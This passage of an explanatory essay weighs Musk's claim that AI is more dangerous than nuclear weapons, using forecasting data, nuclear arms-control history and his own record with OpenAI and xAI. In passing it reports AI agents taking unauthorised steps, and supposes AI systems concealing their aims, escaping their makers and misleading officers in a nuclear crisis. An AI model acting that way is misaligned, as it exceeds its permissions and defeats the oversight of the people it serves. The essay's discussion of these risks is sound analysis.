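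The superforecasters' numbers also allow a rough calculation of expected harm, the standard that Musk's "far more dangerous" seems to set. Subtracting extinction from catastrophe leaves the chance of a disaster with survivors, which is about 3.9% for nuclear weapons and 1.75% for AI. Suppose such a disaster kills exactly 10% of people, the minimum. The expected share of humanity killed is then

- nuclear weapons: 3.9% × 0.1 + 0.074% ≈ 0.47%
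- AI: 1.75% × 0.1 + 0.38% ≈ 0.56%

If it kills half of humanity instead, the order reverses, with about 2.0% for nuclear weapons and 1.3% for AI. Combining medians like this is crude, but neither version makes AI anywhere near "far more" dangerous. These numbers support that claim only if extinction counts as much worse than the deaths of everyone alive, because it also rules out all later generations. Many philosophers do count it that way, though someone who cares only about people living now has no reason to.

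The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave much more lopsided estimates in *The Precipice* (2020), putting the chance of an existential catastrophe over the following century at 10% from AI and 0.1% from nuclear war. "Far more dangerous" is a fair description of that difference. Existential catastrophe is a wider category than extinction, so his figures are not directly comparable with the tournament's. Ord also warned readers not to treat the estimates as precise. In a passage quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, he said they were meant "to show the right order of magnitude".

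### Newer forecasts

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute again asked a panel of AI experts about catastrophe, using the same 10% threshold. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. With rapid progress, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI, leaving about a third for nuclear war, pandemics and everything else. With slow progress, AI's share was about 30%.

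In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or beats the best people at mental and physical work. The pace of progress METR has measured in software makes the slow scenario hard to believe, though this doesn't extend to robots. In the rapid scenario, these experts rank AI above nuclear war as a cause of catastrophe. They are still AI experts, so the same reason for caution applies as in 2022.

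The superforecasters' estimate of the extinction risk from AI is probably out of date too. In a follow-up survey, 78 of them raised it from 0.225% to 1% on the assumption that general AI arrives by 2070. In the spring of 2026, the superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that general AI exists. If that happens, they expect it around 2047, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Had the 2022 group held that view, its estimate for AI would have been most of the way from 0.225% to 1%, or roughly ten times its figure for nuclear weapons.

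*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters on the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median estimate was 5% among experts and 1% among superforecasters.

Those figures conflict with an earlier forecast. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 1.83% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity (some 800 million people) by 2050. Two years later, superforecasters gave a lower chance to an event that needs only one-eightieth as many deaths. The samples and deadlines differed, but not by enough to explain the inconsistency, so estimates of such small probabilities are evidently very unreliable.

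### Do these probabilities mean anything?

Nobody has a track record in forecasting human extinction, but the tournament also included shorter-term questions, and 38 of its 172 questions had known answers by 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that individual participants did no better on these than a formula that extended the current trend. Accuracy also had no clear relation to participants' views on long-term risk, so it doesn't help us decide whether to trust the more worried forecasters or the less worried ones.

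Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. This is a good reason to discount their predictions about timing, but a weaker reason to raise their estimates of harm, because AI that arrives earlier is not more hostile as a result, although it does leave less time to prepare.

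Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out other weaknesses. When the institute asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of about a million. About 42% of the tournament's experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of effective altruists, whose movement has long treated AI as a leading threat. In a later project, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried participants put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

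The ranking may be more reliable than the numbers. The superforecasters, the experts and Ord in his book all rate AI as more likely than nuclear weapons to cause extinction. However, the superforecasters who were best at guessing other people's answers put extinction from AI at only 0.088%, barely above the 0.074% that the whole group gave to nuclear weapons. For a catastrophe with survivors, the ranking depends on whom one asks and how fast one expects AI to improve.

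### How alike are they?

Advanced AI and nuclear weapons are alike in some ways. Both could do harm on a scale that few other technologies could, and governments fear what a rival will do with them. Fear of a German bomb drove the American bomb project, although Germany turned out to be nowhere near building one. A country could race towards superintelligence with equally poor information about its rivals.

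Scientists also warned early in both cases. Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the possibility of atomic bombs in August 1939, six years before Hiroshima. In 2023, leading AI researchers and company heads signed a statement that placed AI alongside nuclear war as a risk. But physicists in 1939 had already observed fission and could calculate how much energy it releases. AI researchers have no comparable theory for predicting how capable a system has to be before it becomes uncontrollable.

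The differences are at least as important, and most of them make AI harder to control. A bomb does nothing until somebody uses it, but AI can cause trouble on its own, and OpenAI's agents have already taken steps nobody authorised. Deterrence also fails against a system that has escaped its makers, because governments hold back from launching missiles for fear of retaliation and such a system has no cities to lose. The threat of retaliation might still restrain the people who build it.

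AI's usefulness also makes it harder to restrict than nuclear weapons. Warheads are for destruction, and a country that gives them up loses no medicines or software. Companies sell AI to anyone who will pay, and strict limits would deprive the public of real benefits. Nuclear power is a partial precedent, because governments spread reactors while trying to stop the spread of bombs. They could do that because a bomb requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are scarce, hard to make and possible for inspectors to count. By contrast, anyone who has an AI model's files can copy them at almost no cost.

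Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium. Very few companies can manufacture them, and the data centres that hold many of them are big and use a lot of electricity. A government that controlled the chips could limit who trains the largest models. It would have much less control over a finished model, which needs far less computing power to run than to train. Better methods also reduce the number of chips needed for a given result, whereas the amount of plutonium a bomb needs can't shrink in the same way.

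A strong reason to consider nuclear weapons more dangerous is that thousands of warheads already exist, and some are ready to launch within minutes. The superintelligence Musk had in mind does not exist, so people still have time to shape it or decide not to build it.

### Could nuclear controls work for AI?

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would own or manage the most dangerous nuclear facilities and the United States would eventually give up its bombs. The plan failed because the Soviet Union wanted American disarmament first. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe drew lessons for AI from the episode in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). They found that radical schemes to control a frightening technology can win broad support, but the support may be shallow or cynical. Any agreement to pause AI would face the same dispute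 about who stops first.

Governments later achieved more modest controls. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear powers and forbids its other members to acquire nuclear weapons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that these members do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Four of the nine nuclear-armed states are now outside the treaty. In December 2025, the Global Challenges Foundation (2025), which studies catastrophic risks, called the prospects for a constructive review conference in 2026 "bleak".

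Governments do not control the nuclear danger well either, and Musk's comparison is misleading if it implies that they do. Experts in the survey by Williams and colleagues thought that six practical policies would together halve the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. The two most popular were a secure communications network for leaders in a crisis and regular reviews of how a launch could happen by accident. The median expert gave each a 15% chance of adoption.

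Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis argued in a 2023 commentary for Chatham House, a London think tank, that the nuclear governance model won't work for AI because software gives inspectors nothing as tangible as uranium to measure. This is a strong objection to copying the International Atomic Energy Agency in full, but a weaker one to a narrower scheme that tracks chips and large data centres. Such a scheme would, however, miss models already in circulation.

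*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, borrows from nuclear deterrence. Its central idea is "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which a state that tries to seize a decisive lead in AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, at first with cyberattacks and as a last resort with strikes on data centres. The paper also proposes controls on chips and measures to prevent the theft of models, to keep chips and models away from terrorists.

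In a reply published by RAND, an American research organisation, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr doubted that a policy of sabotage would bring the stability associated with nuclear deterrence. The difference in timing supports their view. Under nuclear deterrence, a country threatens to respond to an attack, and radar and satellites can detect missiles in flight. Under a policy of sabotage, it would have to act before the dangerous system was finished, based on a guess about what a rival's data centre was doing. If the rival had nuclear weapons, a wrong guess could start the war the policy was meant to avoid.

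The AI rules in force in 2026 are closer to product safety law than to arms control. Since August, the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These are substantial powers over a company that wants European customers, but they do not stop anyone from building a dangerous model elsewhere and keeping it in the laboratory.

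The United States went further on 12 June 2026, when it suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Such an order can work while a company runs a model on its own servers, but not after somebody has published or stolen the model's files. Axios reported in September that the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI. Talks may eventually produce limits, but they don't give inspectors the right to enter laboratories.

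More regulation is likely. The median expert and the median superforecaster on the institute's panel both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Some panellists expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. Musk argues for proactive regulation because he thinks it is too risky to wait for a smaller disaster first. Those panellists' expectation is reasonable for failures that grow gradually, but not for a system that conceals its aims until people can no longer stop it.

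### When AI meets the bomb

On 15 September 2026, Musk warned that it would be very bad if AI could take control of military systems and launch nuclear weapons. The Turkish news report *Elon Musk'tan yapay zekâ için nükleer silah uyarısı* (Demirel, 2026) covered the remark the next day. According to *马斯克警告* (Ifeng, 2026), a post on a Chinese news portal, someone then objected that these systems are physically isolated from the internet, and Musk replied that they presumably still get software updates from time to time.

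He has a point about isolation, since the Stuxnet malware damaged Iranian centrifuges at a site that was not connected to the internet. But breaking into a computer would not normally be enough to launch a missile, which also requires authenticated orders and people to carry them out. An AI system could more easily contribute to a nuclear war by misleading those people. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that it was a false alarm. An officer who had learned to trust a persuasive AI adviser, or who had less time to think, might decide differently.

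*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the Royal United Services Institute in London, takes a more favourable view. It envisages several models mapping how a crisis might escalate or end, with people making the decisions. Military staffs already work this way, but they can examine only a handful of scenarios, while AI could examine millions. Better analysis could reveal a way out of a crisis that tired officials had missed. It could also give them false confidence, because no two countries have ever exchanged nuclear strikes, so nobody can check the models' advice against a real case.

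Safeguards are lagging behind the military adoption of AI. The Global Challenges Foundation's *AI in military decision-making* (2025) describes an accelerating race to build AI into military command systems and warns that the longer it continues, the harder it will be to reverse. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* calls for independent review, audit logs and tests with human operators before anyone uses AI in systems close to nuclear weapons, so that the people in control do more than approve a machine's recommendations.

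This overlap also complicates the forecasts. Participants in the 2022 tournament named nuclear weapons as one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, so a war that began with an AI error could count as both an AI catastrophe and a nuclear one. Part of the danger from AI therefore comes from existing warheads, and taking missiles off high alert would reduce that danger without any agreement about AI.

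## What did the warning change, and did Musk act on it?

Musk's tweet of August 2014 introduced a far larger audience to a worry that a few academics already shared. News sites such as Tech Times and Business Insider pointed out how few research centres worked on the problem, naming the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which Bostrom directed, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. Three days after the tweet, CSER recorded the attention it had received in a notice titled *Elon Musk warns of dangers from artificial intelligence* (2014).

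Both centres were older than the tweet, and Stephen Hawking had published a similar warning with three other scientists that May. In 2014 Musk mainly brought the warning to a wider audience, and five months after the tweet he also contributed money.

### An open letter and ten million dollars

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston charity less than a year old, brought AI researchers together in Puerto Rico in early January 2015. Musk and Hawking sat on its scientific advisory board. On 12 January the institute published an open letter with more than 150 signatures, including those of DeepMind's founders. The signatories asked for research on keeping AI safe and under human control, and mentioned both its "pitfalls" and the possibility that it could end disease and poverty.

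Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who circulated the letter, wanted a text that both people who feared superintelligence and people who thought the press was maligning their field could sign. Oren Etzioni signed it, though he later called the fear of superintelligence a fringe argument. The letter made safety research more respectable, but signing it did not mean agreeing with Musk that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

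Three days later Musk gave FLI $10 million for a research programme. Most of it was for technical work on AI and the rest for fields such as economics, law and ethics, according to CSER (2015). Reviewers recommended 37 teams from almost 300 proposals, as Tegmark (2015) announced in *And the winners are…*. The teams were to receive about $7 million over three years. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, contributed $1,186,000 to the round, so Musk's share was roughly $5.8 million.

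These sums had a large effect because the field was so small. According to Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), a £1 million grant to the Oxford and Cambridge centres was enough to make the Future of Humanity Institute the world's largest institute working on smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts, a tiny group that studies the future of AI, received $49,310. According to Grace's *New funding for AI Impacts* (2015), this and a smaller grant would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016. In 2016, Katja Grace, who led the group, and her colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad, on the scale of human extinction. Later debates about what experts believe have relied heavily on that survey and its successors.

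Musk's grants are the easiest part of his influence to separate from everyone else's. The field would probably still have grown without him, though later, because Open Philanthropy was already interested and went on to spend far more than he did. Not all of that growth lasted, as Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in 2024.

### How much of the public alarm was his doing?

Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz analyzed 30 years of New York Times articles in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017). Discussion of AI rose sharply from 2009, five years before Musk's tweet, and was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic. Fear of losing control of AI grew in the later years. Musk's warning could explain that growth, but Bostrom's book, Hawking's warnings or advances in AI could explain it equally well.

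Opinion polls suggest a different cause. Most people seem to have become concerned about AI after they tried OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, or heard about others who had. The Pew Research Center found that 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021, 38% in December 2022 and 52% in August 2023. Musk had been warning people for eight years before the jump, while ChatGPT had been available for only a few months. Pew asked about AI in daily life, so the answers include worries about jobs and privacy and don't directly measure fear of extinction.

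In March 2023 FLI, the charity Musk had funded eight years earlier, published a second open letter. It asked laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Musk signed it, as Grech (2026) notes in *Dario Is Right*, but the laboratories did not pause.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, which says that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Musk was not among the prominent signatories. The statement is weaker than what Musk said in Austin because it does not rank AI against nuclear war, but it was the closest that leading researchers had come to his comparison. They had their own reasons.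 Hinton, for example, said that the abilities of the new models had changed his mind.

### A laboratory to counter Google

Musk's most consequential response to his own warning was to help found OpenAI. He testified in 2026 that Google co-founder Larry Page had predicted in 2015 that AI would bring utopia and had called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. Musk told the court that OpenAI exists because of that insult, according to *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026). This is Musk's own account of a private quarrel, given in a lawsuit he hoped to win. He also said he wanted a counterweight to Google, which had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent", according to *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026).

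OpenAI began as a non-profit in December 2015. Musk gave it about $38 million by May 2017 (Ortutay, 2026, *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*), nearly four times his gift to FLI, though he had pledged $1 billion. His donations are strong evidence that he took the danger seriously, since he could have founded an ordinary company instead, as he pointed out in court.

Musk's conduct in 2017 is harder to reconcile with the warning. The founders had realised that a non-profit could not raise enough money and were discussing a commercial arm. Musk wanted a majority stake and four of the seven board seats. He testified that new shareholders would have diluted his control over time. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified that Musk would not put that commitment in a contract. When the other founders asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died, he said that perhaps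 it should pass to his children, according to Altman's account in Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018, less than three weeks before he told the audience in Austin that AI was far more dangerous than nukes. In April he warned that the owner of a superintelligence could become an immortal dictator. The OpenAI founders had told Musk a few months earlier that they had much the same worry about him.

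OpenAI, which Musk helped found as a safeguard, set off a commercial race when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google had much of the same technology and would presumably have released something similar in time, but OpenAI probably made the race start sooner, which may be the largest effect Musk's warning has had.

### Calling for a pause and founding xAI

Musk registered a new AI company, X.AI, in Nevada on 9 March 2023. FLI's letter is dated 22 March, so he was preparing to compete with OpenAI when he signed a call for it to pause. The pause would hardly have slowed his company, which had no model close to GPT-4, and would have given him six months to catch up. He announced xAI publicly in July.

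At the UK's AI Safety Summit in November, he told the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that regulation "will be annoying" but that "having a referee is a good thing" (Seal, 2023, *Elon Musk says AI regulation 'will be annoying'*). He also praised Sunak for inviting China. Two days later xAI released its first chatbot, Grok, to a limited group of users.

In August 2024 Musk went beyond general support for regulation and backed a specific bill, California's SB 1047. It would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. It would have applied to xAI if its models passed that threshold. OpenAI opposed the bill. Musk said that it was a tough call and would upset some people, but that the state should probably pass it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. Musk's support for the bill fits his 2017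 request for a regulator better than anything else he has done since leaving OpenAI.

He had also begun to put a number on the risk, which he had not done in Austin. In March 2024 he said he probably agreed with Hinton that the chance of AI ending humanity was about 10% or 20%, and he gave a similar range in Riyadh that October. On Joe Rogan's podcast in February 2025 he put the chance of annihilation at 20%. If the true figure is close to that, "far more dangerous than nukes" is an understatement, since the median nuclear expert in the 2022 forecasting tournament put extinction from nuclear weapons below 1%. But Musk has not explained how he arrives at his odds, and he credited the first estimate to Hinton, so they show what he believes but add no evidence that he is right.

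### Safety at xAI

In January 2025 Musk went to work in the White House for Donald Trump, whose campaign he had helped finance. On his first day in office Trump revoked Joe Biden's order requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Musk may have argued for oversight in private, but his months there produced no agency like the one he had described to the governors.

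That July, Grok generated posts praising Hitler on Musk's social network, X. A day later xAI launched Grok 4 without the safety report that competitors usually publish with a major model. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the missing report "reckless". Both worked for competitors, but anyone could easily check that the report was missing. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI and directs the Center for AI Safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a short report in August, about six weeks after the launch.

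At the launch, Musk showed a different attitude from the one he had shown the governors. He said AI would probably be good for humanity, and that if it wasn't, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen."

xAI did sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI that summer, while objecting to the rest. Against that, Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, reports that xAI has gone to court to block a Minnesota law against using AI to make nude images of people without their consent. The Minnesota case concerns a present harm rather than superintelligence, and a company can support regulation in general and dislike a particular statute. But users had been getting sexualised pictures of real children from Grok, so this was a rule against a harm that had already happened, and the company still resisted it.

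### In court

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, of betraying its mission as a non-profit. When the case came to trial in Oakland in April 2026, he told the jury that AI "could kill us all". Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." With the jury out of the room, she also said that Musk, "despite these risks", was creating a company "in the exact same space".

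Musk's side called Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, as an expert witness. Russell testified that the "winner-take-all" struggle over AI was itself a threat to humanity. This supports Musk's warning, but his own company, xAI, is part of that struggle.

On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted the advisory verdict and dismissed his claims (PBS's *Jury sides with OpenAI*). The jurors answered only the questions about time limits and did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission (The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss*, 2026). They also did not reach OpenAI's defence that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire away its staff for a competing business (Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). Musk called the outcome "a calendar technicality"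 and said he would appeal.

### "Dario is right"

By then xAI had become part of SpaceX, which went on to buy the coding company Cursor for $60 billion. At his first meeting with Cursor's staff, in August, Musk reportedly said that AI would inevitably become impossible for humans to control, and that SpaceX therefore had to build it first. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, objected that it can't matter who builds such a machine first if nobody can control it.

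The remark makes sense if we also assume that the first builder can give a machine values that it will keep after it escapes control. Musk made a similar argument when he launched xAI in 2023, saying that a maximally curious AI would protect humanity because a world with people is more interesting than one without them. This is a weak basis for safety, since biologists find mice interesting and still experiment on them. Grok's record also suggests that xAI cannot yet reliably choose a chatbot's values.

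In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the company of gambling with people's lives. Musk first said the announcement seemed "like a setup" and part of a "psy op" (psychological operation). Then he credited himself with raising the alarm for years and, in Legum's account, more or less agreed that AI had a one-in-ten chance of causing human extinction.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wanted companies to increase AI's capabilities more slowly so that safety work could catch up. He proposed giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and eventually a global agreement that included China. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

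Musk wrote, "Dario is right." He also replied "12 years ago" to his own 2014 tweet, the Russian state news agency Sputnik reported. The old warning seems to have become stronger when retold. Semana's *Elon Musk vuelve a alertar sobre la inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that the 2014 post called general AI a significantly greater risk than nuclear weapons, omitting the original "potentially".

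Grech describes Musk's endorsement as three words that required no sacrifice from him, whereas Altman at least promised to admit evaluators. Grech also complains that neither man defended the proposal after Trump rejected it on 14 September. Musk kept talking about the danger that week, on a podcast and in his remark about nuclear launches, but this did not amount to defending a slowdown.

A slowdown at Anthropic and OpenAI could help Musk's company SpaceX, which has models that compete with theirs. But SpaceX also sells computing capacity to Anthropic, as Legum notes, so a slowdown could hurt it too. Musk endorsed the slower pace weeks after he told Cursor's staff that SpaceX had to win the race.

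### Hypocrisy and its defence

The serious charge against Musk is that when his warning conflicted with his own position in the AI race, he protected his position, with SB 1047 as the main exception. Building a technology he fears is a weaker charge, because plenty of people do that. He told the governors that competition between companies was the reason AI would be unsafe, and he has since started a large competitor. He warned against one person owning a superintelligence after seeking control of OpenAI for himself. When he called for a pause, he was already setting up a new laboratory, which later reported less about safety than the companies he criticised.

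The defence of Musk starts from his 2017 argument that a company that holds back alone just gives the lead to another. Someone who sincerely expects others to build superintelligence may want some say in how it turns out, and can help build it while asking for rules that would bind him too. It is also not strange to build something you think has an 80% chance of going well if you expect it to be built anyway.

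This defence works only if the extra competitor does not speed up the race much and is at least as careful as the companies whose place it takes. OpenAI's history counts against the first condition, and the launch of Grok 4 counts against the second. The defence can justify founding xAI, but it can't excuse Musk for omitting precautions when competition did not force him to, or for running the company less carefully than its rivals. Writing a safety report costs very little compared with training a model, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were publishing theirs while they raced.

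Musk's record doesn't show whether advanced AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons. It is poor evidence even of what he believes, because a sincere believer with his ambitions and a cynic using fear to hold back competitors could both have acted in much the same way. Even if we knew he fully believed his warning, we would learn little about AI, because he has shown the public no private evidence for the danger. The results Højmark and colleagues got from OpenAI's models don't depend on whether Musk founded any companies.

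Musk's conduct is relevant to his claim that companies will not slow down by themselves, which is part of his case for a regulator. He has put the chance of annihilation as high as 20% and has called for a pause, but in August 2026 he still wanted his own company to win the AI race.
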